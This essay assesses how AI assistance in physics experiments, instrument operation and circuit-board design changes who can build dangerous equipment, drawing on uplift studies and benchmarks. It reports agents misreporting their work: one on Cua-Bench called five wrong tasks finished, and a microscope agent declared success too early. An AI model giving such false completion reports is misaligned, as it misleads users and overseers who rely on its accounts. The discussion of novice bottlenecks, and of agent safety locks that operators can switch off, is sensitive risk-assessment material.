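# AI in Experimental Physics and Hardware Design, and Who Can Build Dangerous Equipment

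## What it takes to build a working device, and what makes one dangerous

AI systems can now explain a circuit, draft a mechanical drawing, write the software that runs a machine and answer a beginner's questions at the workbench. People used to get this help from an engineer, a teacher or a knowledgeable friend, and many had no one to ask. If expert guidance becomes easy to get, it may change who can build what. For most devices this matters mainly to hobbyists and manufacturers, but it becomes a matter of public safety when the equipment can seriously injure the person who builds it or other people. Such dangerous equipment ranges from high-voltage and radiation apparatus to weapons.

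Guidance alone is not enough to build a working device. How much it helps depends on where in a project people fail and why.

### Six stages of a hardware project

A builder has to specify what the device must do, design it, obtain the parts, fabricate and assemble them, diagnose faults, and operate the device without getting hurt. These steps don't have a strict order, since a fault found in testing can require a change to the design. NASA's *SEH 5.0 Product Realization*, a chapter of its systems engineering handbook, describes the process as iterative.

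Specifying a device is hard because a product can meet its written specification and still not do what its users needed. NASA's engineers therefore check a finished product against the specification and the users' needs separately. A beginner who does not know which quantities matter will not notice that a chatbot has left one out.

Designing turns the specification into calculations, a choice of components and a set of drawings. Much of this is explicit knowledge, which people can write down and others can follow, so a system trained largely on text can probably help most at this stage.

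Obtaining parts takes money, a willing supplier and sometimes a licence. The builder can make, buy or reuse each part. People who build from salvage routinely trust a part because it worked in another system, a practice NASA warns against.

Fabrication and assembly need tools and skilled workers. NASA's list of what should be ready before production begins includes cutting machines and trained operators as well as complete drawings. Robots are so far an uneven substitute for skilled workers. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) reports how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra performed on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems. It scored 90 to 100 on several simple placing tasks but 15 on installing a gear.

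In *Electronics lab instructors' approaches to troubleshooting instruction*, Dounas-Frazer and Lewandowski (2016) interviewed 20 instructors, who generally held that circuits rarely work as intended when first built. One instructor said students have to get over the belief that a circuit wired as the diagram shows must work.

A small experiment suggests how much effort troubleshooting can take. Dounas-Frazer, Van De Bogart and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the role of model-based reasoning while troubleshooting an electric circuit*, gave eight pairs of physics students a harmless amplifier with two faults, along with its schematic and the data sheet for its chips. The students had taken a course on such circuits. Two pairs repaired the amplifier in 20 to 25 minutes, and the other six worked on it for 40 to 45 minutes. The faults were a wrong resistor and a dead chip. Replacing the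 resistor alone did not change the output, so this correct repair seemed not to have worked.

The students had the relevant documents in front of them, but tacit knowledge takes longer to acquire. This is the skill and judgment that people learn by practice or from other practitioners and find hard to write down. Dounas-Frazer and colleagues list six kinds of knowledge used in fault-finding, including experience, which means remembering what caused a symptom last time. Historians have also used tacit knowledge to explain why having a technology's documents has not always been enough to reproduce it.

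Some tacit knowledge can be made explicit, though. Some of what the instructors valued is easy to state, such as testing a circuit at its midpoint to find which half contains the fault, and a chatbot can explain that to anyone who asks. Finding out whether a chatbot can also substitute for experience would take experiments with people doing hands-on work at a bench.

The last stage, operating safely, depends on knowing about hazards that a working device does not reveal.

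### Three classes of dangerous equipment

Some apparatus is hazardous mainly to its builder, such as the high-voltage equipment used in fractal wood burning, a craft in which people scorch branching patterns into wood. The Electrical Safety Foundation International cites a count of at least 33 deaths since 2016. The dead include hobbyists and an electrician, according to the American Association of Woodturners' *Fractal burning has killed and could kill you* (2021). *Fractal wood burning remains a potentially lethal recreational activity* (Byard and Langlois, 2025) describes two more electrocutions and notes that accidental contact is enough to kill.

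*DIY electrical projects can kill you*, from Ontario's Electrical Safety Authority, warns that many of the online videos and articles behind such projects contain extremely dangerous advice. In these cases, the instructions were good enough for people to build a working device, but they died operating it. Guidance that is easier to get could make this better or worse, depending on whether it includes the safety warnings as well as the wiring instructions. The fusor, a tabletop fusion apparatus that one student built with a chatbot's help, also belongs to this group of working devices that can be deadly to operate.

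Factories and hospitals need accurate machine tools, lasers and vacuum systems, but so do weapons programmes, which makes this precision equipment dual-use. The danger comes mostly from what it helps to make. Building it is difficult because it must stay accurate over time, and a machine that holds its tolerance once and then drifts is of little use.

People who build weapons to injure others may face tight controls on materials, and they have to work in secret. This means they can't safely ask for much of the help that hobbyists get, for example by posting a photograph of a dead circuit on a forum.

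Evidence about one class therefore does not automatically apply to another, because the hardest stage may be different. A teenager who succeeds with a high-voltage project may still be unable to grind a part to within a few thousandths of a millimetre, or to obtain a material that governments guard. The hardest stage differs even among weapons. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) contrasts nuclear weapons, which states can restrain by controlling fissile material, with biological weapons, where practical skill is a main barrier.

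An Amazon study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), found the same unevenness. Non-experts wrote attack plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios, using either a language model or ordinary internet search. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The study confirmed a material gain from the model only in the radiological domain. Because only plans were graded, the results don't show what any of the participants could have built.

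### Uplift, and for whom

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the other resources they would have used. Good instructions from a model provide little uplift if a search engine would have led to a plan of similar quality. Gupta and colleagues report that model-assisted plans sometimes earned expert-level ratings for their instructions, including in domains where they confirmed no uplift.

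Not all organizations use "uplift" this way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) records that RAND, a US research institute, counts any improvement in human performance from access to AI as uplift, while the UK's AI Safety Institute associates the term with harmful tasks by bad actors. OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, rather than a change in human performance. "Uplift" results from such sources therefore measure different quantities and can't simply be added together.

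A novice is a person without training or experience in the task at hand, whatever their other education, so a professor of theoretical physics can be a novice at soldering. Studies define novices differently. Gupta and colleagues required at least one college-level course for their chemical scenarios but no background for the nuclear one. A builder's resources also matter, because a novice with money can hire a machinist. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes potential attackers by their technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and time.

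AI increases the number of people who can build a device when it helps a beginner build a first working one, but not when it helps an engineer who could already build it finish in two days instead of two weeks. Both gains can matter, since faster experts produce more devices and attempt harder ones, but measuring how much time professionals save does not show that any beginner can now build the device.

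### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a novice tries to build a device and has some chance of completing each stage, given success at the earlier ones. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Stage | Without AI | AI helps with design | AI also helps with fault-finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifying | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Designing | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Obtaining parts | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
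| Fabricating and assembling | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Finding faults | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Operating safely | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **All six (product)** | **0.24%** | **0.96%** | **1.92%** |

If AI quadruples a novice's chance of producing a sound design, it also quadruples the chance of finishing a working device, but the novice still fails more than 99 times in 100. If AI also doubles the chance of finding the faults, the chance of finishing doubles too. Of 10,000 such novices, about 24 would succeed without AI, 96 with design help, and 192 with both kinds of help. Easier access to guidance may also change how many people try, which these figures don't include.

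Perfecting a stage that has chance *p* of success multiplies the total chance by 1/*p*, which limits how much help with any one stage can do. Design has a chance of 0.2 in this example, so even a flawless design tool would raise the total at most fivefold, from 0.24% to 1.2%. Perfecting the supply of parts would raise it by a factor of only 1.67. The bottleneck is the stage that most limits the chance of finishing, and here design and fault-finding are tied. Once AI has raised design to 0.8, fault-finding is the only bottleneck.

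Economists have models with the same structure. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) multiply the qualities of the tasks in a production process and conclude that the structure of the bottlenecks matters more than the average share of tasks that can be automated. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) add that a firm's gain depends on whether the steps AI can do are adjacent, because the firm can then hand them over together. In a hardware project, specifying and designing are adjacent, but fault-finding comes after two stages that need suppliers and manual work.

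The simple product has several errors, some of them large. One is that it ignores retries, and most builders try again after a failure. If the novice without AI gets three independent tries at every stage except operation, where a failure may rule out another try, the total rises from 0.24% to about 7.6%. That gain is larger than any AI produced in the table. It also suggests that AI could help in a way the table leaves out, because quick answers let a builder make more attempts in a month even if each attempt is no more likely to work.

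The stages may also depend on one another more than the table assumes. If the one novice in five who can design the device is also the one who can find its faults, the starting chance of success is 1.2%, because everyone who passes the design stage also passes fault-finding. If AI then raises the chance of passing the design stage to 0.8, the total stays at 1.2%, because the additional novices who pass still can't find the device's faults. Links between stages can also make AI more helpful. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, automating one task frees time for the rest, so a novice who saves three months on design can spend them at the bench.

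A builder can buy a finished module or pay a workshop to skip a stage that would otherwise lower the chance of success. Because this help is available without AI, it raises the baseline chance of success and reduces the uplift from AI.

A small experiment shows both how success rates multiply across steps and the limits of that calculation. Romero-Severson and colleagues had ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no wet-lab experience attempt a harmless three-day procedure with bacteria. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. In the internet-only group, 80% passed the first day, 25% of those passed the second, and all of the remainder passed the third, for an overall rate of 20%. The AI group's daily rates were 100%, 60% and 100%, or 60% overall. A second try raised the AI group's overall rate to 80% and the internet-only group's to either 40% or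 60% (the paper's figures are inconsistent).

With five people in each group, the gap could easily be due to chance. The laboratory also supplied the materials and equipment, and an expert stepped in when people got stuck, so the trial tested only part of what a project involves.

Multiplying the probabilities of many stages can also make an outcome look less likely than it is. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2% overall. Trump won the nomination. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called this pattern the multiple-stage fallacy. People forget that someone who has passed four stages is probably more likely to pass the next. They also overlook other routes to the outcome and assign middling odds to every stage, so a long enough list makes any outcome look very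 unlikely.

Jeff Kaufman, whose estimates Yudkowsky had also criticised, replied that he had used conditional probabilities all along and asked for more evidence that the method misleads. That seems fair. The method is sound when the conditional probabilities are sound, but hardly anyone has measured them for dangerous devices. Mueller (2008), in *The Atomic Terrorist*, judged nuclear terrorism vanishingly unlikely because it requires clearing a series of independent barriers. That conclusion depends heavily on the barriers being independent, but a group rich and disciplined enough to clear one is more likely to clear the next.

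### What different kinds of evidence can establish

A demonstration shows that an AI system did something at least once, under conditions its developers chose. A benchmark measures how often the system succeeds at fixed tasks, with no novice involved. A well-documented case of one person building a device proves that it is possible, but doesn't show how many others tried and gave up, or what that person could have built using only library materials.

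A randomized controlled trial, which assigns people by chance to work with or without AI, is the most direct way to measure uplift. Its result applies to the people, task and model tested, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises treating a single study as information about one configuration. Models also change faster than trials finish. Historical studies follow whole projects over years, which no trial does. They can show which stage stopped people who already had the documents, but they predate AI tutors that answer questions at any hour.

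Tests of public chatbots show what a service will tell a stranger on a given day, but not whether the stranger could act on the answer. Criminal cases are the evidence closest to actual harm, and they show what some attackers asked for and did. However, they over-represent people who got caught, and a chat log in a court file rarely shows whether a search engine would have helped the defendant just as much.

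## AI in experimental physics: designing, calculating and running experiments

Physicists use AI to design instruments, to do the calculations behind them and to operate existing apparatus. These uses lower different barriers. Even an excellent design must still be built, and an agent (an AI system that takes actions through software or machines) can run an instrument only for people who have one. Most of the evidence is demonstrations by specialists, though there is also a good benchmark for calculation.

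### Designing: Urania and its successors

*Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) introduced Urania, a program that searches for new layouts for gravitational-wave detectors. *Physical Review X* published the work in April 2025. Urania is a numerical optimizer, not a chatbot, and it adjusts a long list of numbers to improve a score.

The detectors are interferometers. In LIGO, the American observatory that first detected gravitational waves, a laser beam splits in two, travels down two four-kilometre arms at right angles, bounces off mirrors and recombines. The recombined light depends on the difference between the arm lengths. A passing gravitational wave changes that difference by less than the width of a proton. Physicists rate a detector by its strain sensitivity, the noise at the readout divided by the instrument's response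 to a wave. They calculate it separately for each frequency, and a lower value means the detector can pick up a weaker wave.

Engineers have long used computers to tune the settings of a known layout. Searching through layouts is much harder because there are so many. With one laser, two light detectors and four mirrors or beam splitters, Krenn and colleagues count 3,000 distinct layouts. With ten such elements there are more than 100 million, and each has its own settings to tune.

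They solved this by putting every layout into one template. The template is a square grid of cells, each with a beam splitter (or a device that routes light in one direction) surrounded by four mirrors. Light enters from three sides of the grid and leaves for the detector on the fourth. A mirror that transmits all the light has no effect, so the program can remove a mirror by setting its transmission to the maximum. Choosing a layout then means choosing numbers, such as transmissions, distances, mirror masses and laser powers. A grid of three by three cells has up to 187 of them. With the right values, the grid reproduces LIGO Voyager, a planned successor to the present detectors.

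The program needs a single score to improve. Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, write the score for the same kind of grid as

score = (1/*N*) Σ log *S*(*f*ᵢ) + penalties

where *S*(*f*ᵢ) is the strain sensitivity at the *i*-th of *N* frequencies. The optimizer tries to make the score as low as possible. Because of the logarithm, halving *S* counts equally at every frequency. The penalties rule out designs that send more light through a component than it can withstand. Urania's version covers 100 frequencies, since with fewer the search often settled on pathological designs.

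The program lowers the score by following the score's gradient, which shows how the score responds to a small change in each number. Finesse, the simulator LIGO's physicists use, doesn't supply gradients, so the program estimates them by changing one number slightly, rerunning the simulation and repeating this for every other number. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues put one step at more than three minutes for a grid with 169 parameters. Urania ran 1,000 such searches in parallel, starting from designs in a shared pool. It picked better designs more often than weaker ones, and added a little random noise to help searches escape dead ends. The whole effort took about 1.5 million processor-hours.

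Alongside the searches, a second routine removed elements at random and kept the simpler design if it was no less sensitive. People then simplified the designs further. Rana Adhikari told Quanta Magazine (*AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*) that the first outputs were "just a mess", and his team spent months working out why one of the cleaned-up designs performed so well. That design sent the light around an extra three-kilometre ring before detection, probably using a theoretical idea that Russian physicists had published decades earlier and nobody had tried.

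In simulation, 50 of Urania's designs outperform Voyager, even after the researchers tuned Voyager's settings for the same target. The best broadband design is up to 4.2 times as sensitive, and the best design for the signals that follow a collision of two neutron stars is on average 4.1 times as sensitive. A detector that reaches 4.1 times as far surveys about 4.1³, or 69, times the volume of space, roughly the increase in detections that Krenn and colleagues predict. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, a web page from Adhikari's research group, gives a lower figure, 50 times.

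The Caltech page says that nobody has built any of the new layouts, and it suggests a tabletop prototype as a first test. It also says that the simulations leave out effects such as ground vibration and the thermal motion of the mirror suspensions, and that adding them may change which layout is best. Some beam splitters would have to meet their specified reflectivity to within about 0.1%.

One AI-generated physics design became a working experiment. Mario Krenn's group wrote a program called PyTheus for tabletop quantum optics, and it produced a simpler way to entangle two particles of light that have never interacted (to make them share a single quantum state). Krenn at first thought the design must be wrong. A team at Nanjing University built it, and Quanta Magazine reports that it worked as intended. The case is good evidence that a program can produce a sound and original design, but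 because the builders were specialists in quantum optics, it doesn't show whether anyone else could have built it.

Later work has mostly made the search faster. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate Finesse, starting with a million random designs, of which fewer than 5% respected the hardware limits. Their system optimizes designs using the network, checks the results with Finesse, and retrains the network on them. On the largest grid, it took about seven and a half hours to reach a sensitivity that direct optimization did not reach in five days. On the smallest grid, direct optimization found the better design. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, which used graphics processors in addition to the same conventional processors as direct optimization. The team used a few simple layouts and doesn't claim to have matched state-of-the-art detectors.

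*Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks* (2026) adds reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, for choices that gradients can't guide, such as which material to use. In *ADAPT for Science* (2026), a group of AI agents proposes detectors, which are scored by a simulator that supplies gradients.

Anyone can now install a simulator of that kind. *Differometor*, a free package from Krenn's Artificial Scientist Lab, runs these optimizations up to 160 times faster than Finesse. Its documentation includes an example that starts from random settings and takes about two minutes on a graphics card. Roughly a third of the attempts beat Voyager's sensitivity. But the example has no physical limits, and the documentation warns that "such a solution probably burns the mirrors." A beginner could run the example, but knowing which limits to add takes expertise.

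### Calculating: TheoPhysEval

Much of the design of any apparatus is calculation, and AI systems have become very good at it. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in fields ranging from fluid flow to gravitation. Most involve applying a known technique to a new case. The team estimates that a world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less without AI, while experts in neighbouring fields would need much longer. One problem is to find the width of the disturbances that form when a fluid flows over a flat plate, which requires setting up a three-dimensional simulation, running it and analysing the result.

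The agents got only the text of each problem. They could write and run programs on a virtual machine with 4 gigabytes of memory, usually for up to eight hours. The answers were numbers that were hard to guess. Each agent attempted the full set once with web search and once without.

| Agent | Solved with web search (of 50) | Solved without (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 49 | 46 |
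| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

With web search, Astra's 50 attempts cost $116.28, or about $2.33 per problem. It missed one problem, which no other agent solved either. That problem gives a curve and asks for an equation that would generate it. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but after they consulted the specialists who had set those problems, it became clear that the mistakes were in the specialists' own solutions.

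Each agent ran only once, so a gap of two or three problems between agents could be chance. Some contributors had used AI to help solve their own problems, so the team can't rule out that answers leaked. No group of physicists took the same test, so the comparison with human experts relies on estimates of how long the problems would take them. These limitations cast little doubt on the main result that anyone with a few dollars can get research-level calculations done correctly.

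Taking away web search made little difference. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorized large parts of the physics literature, including formulas that a person would have to look up. A novice therefore no longer needs a research library to get explicit knowledge, or years of reading to find the right paper. DeepSeek and GLM, open-weight models that anyone can download, run and modify, solved about half of the problems.

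But a novice would have trouble catching the remaining errors. In one problem about a four-dimensional spacetime, Gemini and GLM used formulas from a paper on the five-dimensional case without adapting them. Chandra and colleagues note that some of the weaker models' errors would have been obvious to an expert. Without web search, even Astra rejected two solvable problems as impossible.

Before the agents started, the specialists had also chosen the questions, decided which quantities mattered and supplied the values. Chandra and colleagues point out that a concrete calculation with a checkable answer appears only late in a piece of research. In a hardware project, someone has to specify the device before calculating anything. A novice could ask an agent to help specify it, but TheoPhysEval didn't test that.

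### Running: agents at the controls of real instruments

Agents usually operate laboratory equipment through an intermediate software layer. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (2026) describes the common pattern, in which this layer turns the model's output into commands and may also check that they are safe. People decide in advance which commands the layer will allow.

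In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility*, Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues (2025) connected an agent to the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator in California that produces X-rays for dozens of experiments at once. Any interruption of the beam means at least half an hour of lost time. A user asked the agent to find the range over which certain magnets had moved in the previous three days, then move each one through that range and back while measuring the size of the beam. The agent found the right control channels, wrote the scripts, ran the scan and plotted the results.

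The agent could read data freely, but an operator had to approve anything that changed the machine's settings. Preparation took a few minutes, whereas an expert would have needed several hours to write and debug the scripts. The measurement still took about an hour. Hellert and colleagues describe this one task in detail but report no success rate or failures. The person who wrote the request knew how to do the experiment and specified the number of measurement points, the waiting time and the sampling rate.

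*Lightfall* (2026) reports a similar session in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran a scan on a real X-ray beamline. The beamline's control software rejects unsafe commands from both the model and human operators.

*Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at Boston College in which AI agents had to prepare the tip of a microscope that images single atoms. The microscope scans a very sharp metal tip across a surface and measures a tiny electric current. Before it can produce good images, an operator has to reshape the tip by touching it to the sample or applying voltage pulses. Nobody can see the end of the tip or predict what a pulse will do to it. In one run, a pulse made the tip worse and a second, identical pulse sharpened it. The job can take an expert hours of trial and error and relies heavily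 on tacit knowledge.

The agents could use only the controls the researchers had listed, and the software refused commands that would change the instrument until a person enabled them. A human expert then trained the system as an apprentice. At first it had to ask permission for each action. The expert taught it the procedures and how to tell a dirty surface from a bad tip, and corrected its mistakes. In its final training run it still needed two messages from the expert.

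After that, two agents finished the job with no further help, and an expert confirmed the results. One used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and took 71 minutes. The other used Claude Opus 5 and took 116 minutes on a microscope whose positioning motor had jammed, a fault the researchers had disclosed at the start. A smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, failed with the same instructions. Cheng and colleagues describe individual runs and give no overall success rate.

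The agents did worse when the researchers did not tell them what was wrong. In one test the researchers bent a tip on purpose. The agent reported success too early, and the operator rejected this. The agent later suggested that the tip had a second point, tried every procedure it had, and stopped without identifying the bend. The human expert who took over couldn't get a good image either. In another run the agent worked for 222 minutes without finding a clean patch of sample and recommended replacing the tip. A person turned the sample holder by hand, which the software could not do, and the agent finished 29 minutes later.

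When the motor first jammed, the agent concluded that the tip had moved off the sample and commanded longer movements. An operator had to explain the fault and raise the motor's voltage, which the researchers had blocked the agent from changing as a precaution. Even then, 6,000 commanded steps moved the tip only about 6.5 nanometres, but the agent eventually produced a usable tip.

These failures resemble those of the students with the faulty amplifier. The agents could tell that something was wrong but kept returning to the explanations they had learned in training. The experiment also shows that some of an expert's tacit knowledge can be written down. By the end, the system had stored 40 notes for later use, including one on a sequence of motor movements that was safe on this sample but dangerous on another. Such notes may be of little use in a different laboratory, and someone with the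 skill had to teach them to the system.

*Vibe Calibration* (2026) describes an agent that calibrated a 112-qubit quantum processor by following written procedures based on expert practice, with quality checks and rules for retrying. Some of the models the researchers tested, depending on their size and training, used memorized patterns instead of following a new procedure.

AI can also control machines that are too fast for a person to steer. *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (2026) reports two experimental runs on DIII-D, an American fusion machine that holds hot plasma in a magnetic field. A controller trained by reinforcement learning only had to steer the plasma's shape along a set path. In one run, a key point on the plasma's edge was 6.9 centimetres off target, compared with 2.8 in a simulation of the same run. In part of the other run, the overall shape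 was closer to its target on the real machine than in the simulation. Two runs are too few to estimate a failure rate.

### What the results mean for non-specialists

| Work | People involved | What they already had | What the AI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urania | Detector physicists | A trusted simulator and a large computing budget | Much of the designing |
| TheoPhysEval | Specialists who set the problems | A well-posed question | Calculation, one part of designing |
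| Advanced Light Source | Accelerator physicists | A working accelerator and its operators | Writing control scripts and running a measurement |
| Tunneling microscope | A microscopy group | A working microscope and an expert teacher | Operating, with some fault-finding |

No AI system in this work obtained parts or fabricated anything, and every agent that ran an instrument used one that professionals had already built. None of the studies put a novice in charge, so they mostly show that AI saves experts time.

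The calculation result applies most readily to beginners, because an agent that needs no hints from a specialist will work just as well for anyone who can state the problem. It makes a large improvement in the design stage plausible, although in the first section's invented example, a novice with a flawless design tool was still very unlikely to finish.

An organized group stands to gain more from AI than a lone beginner. A team with a workshop, money and a few competent engineers may lack only a specialist in one branch of physics, and an AI agent can now do many of that specialist's calculations for a few dollars each. The team would still have to make the parts accurately, but it could try more designs and would need to recruit one fewer expert.

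The restrictions on these agents would not hold back such a group. Laboratories set them to protect their own instruments and staff, and whoever owns a machine decides what an agent may do with it. The control software from the microscope experiment is public, and its main safety lock is a setting that the operator can switch off.

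## AI in circuit and mechanical design

Most instruments that AI has designed for physicists exist only in simulation. Circuit boards and mechanical parts are easier to follow from an AI's output to a finished object, because commercial factories will make them from uploaded files. They also matter for a wider range of equipment, since almost any powered device, dangerous or harmless, needs control circuits and parts that fit together.

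### How a circuit board gets made

A circuit board begins as a schematic, a diagram that shows which component pins connect to each other but not where the components go on the board. To draw one, a designer has to choose components that work together. This mostly means reading datasheets, in which manufacturers give each component's limits and the purpose of each pin.

Laying out a printed circuit board (PCB) takes two steps. Placement fixes the position of every component, and routing draws the copper tracks between them, often on several layers. *Can LLMs Design PCBs?* (2026), a post by Quilter, a company that sells layout software, explains that the steps are hard to separate because nobody can judge a placement without trying to route it. Programs called autorouters have drawn tracks since the 1970s, but they take the placement as given, and engineers learned not to trust the results.

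Software then checks the design. An electrical rule check looks for mistakes such as an unconnected power pin. A design rule check looks for copper that is too thin or too closely spaced for the factory to make reliably. A board can pass both checks and still not work, for example because a fast signal's return current lacks an unbroken path, or because two tracks that run side by side interfere with each other.

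A factory makes the bare board and, for an extra fee, solders on the components. Most electrical mistakes show up when the board is first switched on. Fixing one can mean changing the design files and paying for a new batch, which engineers call a respin.

AI can help with every step of making a circuit board before fabrication. Language models draft schematics, specialised programs and now general-purpose models do layout, and both kinds can use the results of the rule checks. A factory then makes the board, and whoever ordered it has to find any faults. Because a beginner can buy fabrication and assembly, design and fault-finding are more likely to be bottlenecks for a circuit board than for a device the builder must make by hand. Good design software could therefore make more difference for circuit boards than for devices that are hard to fabricate.

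### Project Speedrun

In Project Speedrun, one engineer, Ben Jordan, used Quilter's software to lay out a small computer with 843 components on two boards. Quilter's *Project 27*, an account of the same project, reports that he spent 38.5 hours on the design. Professional designers had quoted 428 hours for the job. Both boards worked when first switched on. Nijhawan (2026) reports in the trade publication All About Circuits that the computer booted Debian, a version of the Linux operating system.

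Quilter's layout software is a reinforcement learning system, not a language model. It proposes many combinations of placement and routing, checks each one with programs that calculate its electrical behaviour, and returns a ranked set. This took 27 hours of computing for Speedrun.

Jordan had a lot to do before and after that run. He based the schematic on a reference platform from the chipmaker NXP, so he did not have to invent the computer's basic design. According to Quilter's guide to the project, the team then prepared the constraints. The software had identified the capacitors that steady each chip's power supply, but a few of its guesses could be wrong, so the team checked every one. They also set electrical targets for the pairs of tracks that carry fast signals and marked components that needed special care. The software completed 98% of the routing. Jordan then tidied the areas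 of copper that distribute power and swapped the outlines of a few parts.

The successful boot is good evidence that the layout was sound. PCD&F, a trade magazine, reports that teams typically plan for as many as three to five respins on such a project, and Speedrun needed none. Quilter has published the design files, so other engineers can inspect them.

The elevenfold time saving is less certain. All the figures come from Quilter, which sells the software, and they cover a single project that it chose. The 428 hours are a quote for doing the work by hand (238 hours for one board and 190 for the other), and nobody did that work for comparison.

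Quilter used a commercial factory, Sierra Circuits, at its standard rates, and concludes that anyone can reproduce the result with off-the-shelf services. That is true of the fabrication, but someone without training could not have prepared the schematic or known which electrical targets to set. Speedrun suggests that an engineer who can do both may no longer need a layout specialist.

### GPT-6 Astra in KiCad

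OpenAI has demonstrated circuit-board layout with a model that people can use without specialised layout software. The company launched GPT-6 Astra on 4 September 2026 with a video of the model working in KiCad, a free program for designing circuit boards. Starting from a finished schematic, Astra places the components and routes the copper. According to Quilter, the clip condenses a run of 2 minutes and 54 seconds into 15 seconds, and OpenAI describes the result as a "manufacturable PCB". The launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists electrical engineering among the fields in which the model can operate software but gives no benchmark result for circuit boards.

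Quilter, whose product competes with this use of Astra, still called the video the strongest result any lab had shown for an AI operating electronics software. Its main criticism was that "manufacturable" means only that a factory could make the board from the files. Quilter has a commercial interest in this criticism, but it is right that neither the video nor the launch page shows that the finished board works.

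Quilter also argues that language models are badly suited to layout in general. Most professional designs are secret, so the models have few good examples to learn from. They place components first and route them afterwards, as the old autorouters did. They have also done poorly on tests of spatial reasoning. This argument is weaker, because those tests predate Astra and the company accepts that a model could use other programs for the physics, as models already do for arithmetic.

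Users report mixed results. Quilter quotes a KiCad forum member who found such set-ups "moderately good at PCB design but still very bad with high frequency signals". It also mentions a hobbyist who had AI design three modest boards that all worked the first time. These reports show that the method sometimes produces working hardware outside company demonstrations, but not how often, because people may be more likely to write about a success than a failure.

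If that becomes routine, layout will stop being an obstacle for simple boards. KiCad is free, and OpenAI includes Astra in its paid ChatGPT plans. The user would still need a correct schematic.

### Testing whether AI-designed circuits work

*HWE-Bench* (Qiu, Xiao and Pan, 2026) tested language models directly on schematic design, using 300 board designs from open hardware projects. The model received a description of what each circuit should do and datasheets that the researchers had already converted into a structured format. It had to produce the full list of connections. Software checked this list against rules and simulated the circuit.

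Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best of the six models, averaging 77.7% on the rule checks and 67.9% in simulation, but only 8.15% of its designs were correct overall. Success rates multiply across the connections on a board, as they do across the stages of a project. A model that passed each of ten independent checks 78% of the time would pass all ten about 8% of the time (0.78¹⁰ ≈ 0.08).

The models rarely made mistakes with pins that have standard names, such as those for a USB connection. They made mistakes much more often with pins that can serve several purposes but only one at a time. In a design for a soldering station, a model gave one transistor terminal conflicting roles in two parts of the circuit. Qiu and colleagues removed this error by making the model work out the signal path before assigning components. A user who knows to ask for that step may therefore get better designs.

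*EDA Bench* (2026) also covers layout. An agent has to recreate one of 35 open-hardware boards as a complete KiCad project. The grading software reads the copper tracks from the agent's files, simulates the board and checks its behaviour at the connectors. The original boards all score 100%, and deliberately broken versions score at most 15%.

With one setting, GPT-5.5 produced projects that the grader could read for all 35 boards, but it scored only 2.79%. With more reasoning, it produced only 21 readable projects but scored 4.58%, the highest of any system. A file that opens correctly in KiCad is therefore poor evidence of a working board, which supports Quilter's complaint about the Astra video. Even these low scores may overstate the agents' ability, because the agents could search the web and the original designs are public. In separate runs without web access, GPT-5.5 produced no readable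 projects.

Snorkel AI's *Cua-Bench* tested an agent that operates KiCad on screen, as Astra does in the video. The agent completed 4 of 25 schematic tasks, all of which involved changing a single component in an existing schematic. It failed all 16 tasks that required building a schematic from scratch. It also said five tasks were finished when the results were wrong, and a beginner might well have believed it.

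All three sets of results are older than Astra, so they say little about what the newest models can do. EEBench does include Astra, and its scores are far higher. The company atopile runs and funds this benchmark, and it sells a tool that lets people and AI agents design KiCad boards by writing code. Quilter explains that EEBench uses simulation to judge analog and digital circuits in 13 tasks, without any layout or manufacturing. The score combines two measures:

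score = 0.65 × technical performance + 0.35 × cost efficiency

Cost efficiency compares the price of the chosen components with that of a reference list. In September 2026, Astra scored 69.3%, plus or minus 10%, about the same as Claude Opus 5. By the November snapshot, the top score was 83.9%.

Astra's score of 69.3% combines technical performance and cost, so it is not the percentage of circuits that worked. Its designs could have reached that score with full marks for cost and a technical score of about 53%, or with perfect technical performance and a cost score of about 12%. Someone who wants to know whether a circuit will work needs to see the technical score separately.

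### Testing mechanical parts

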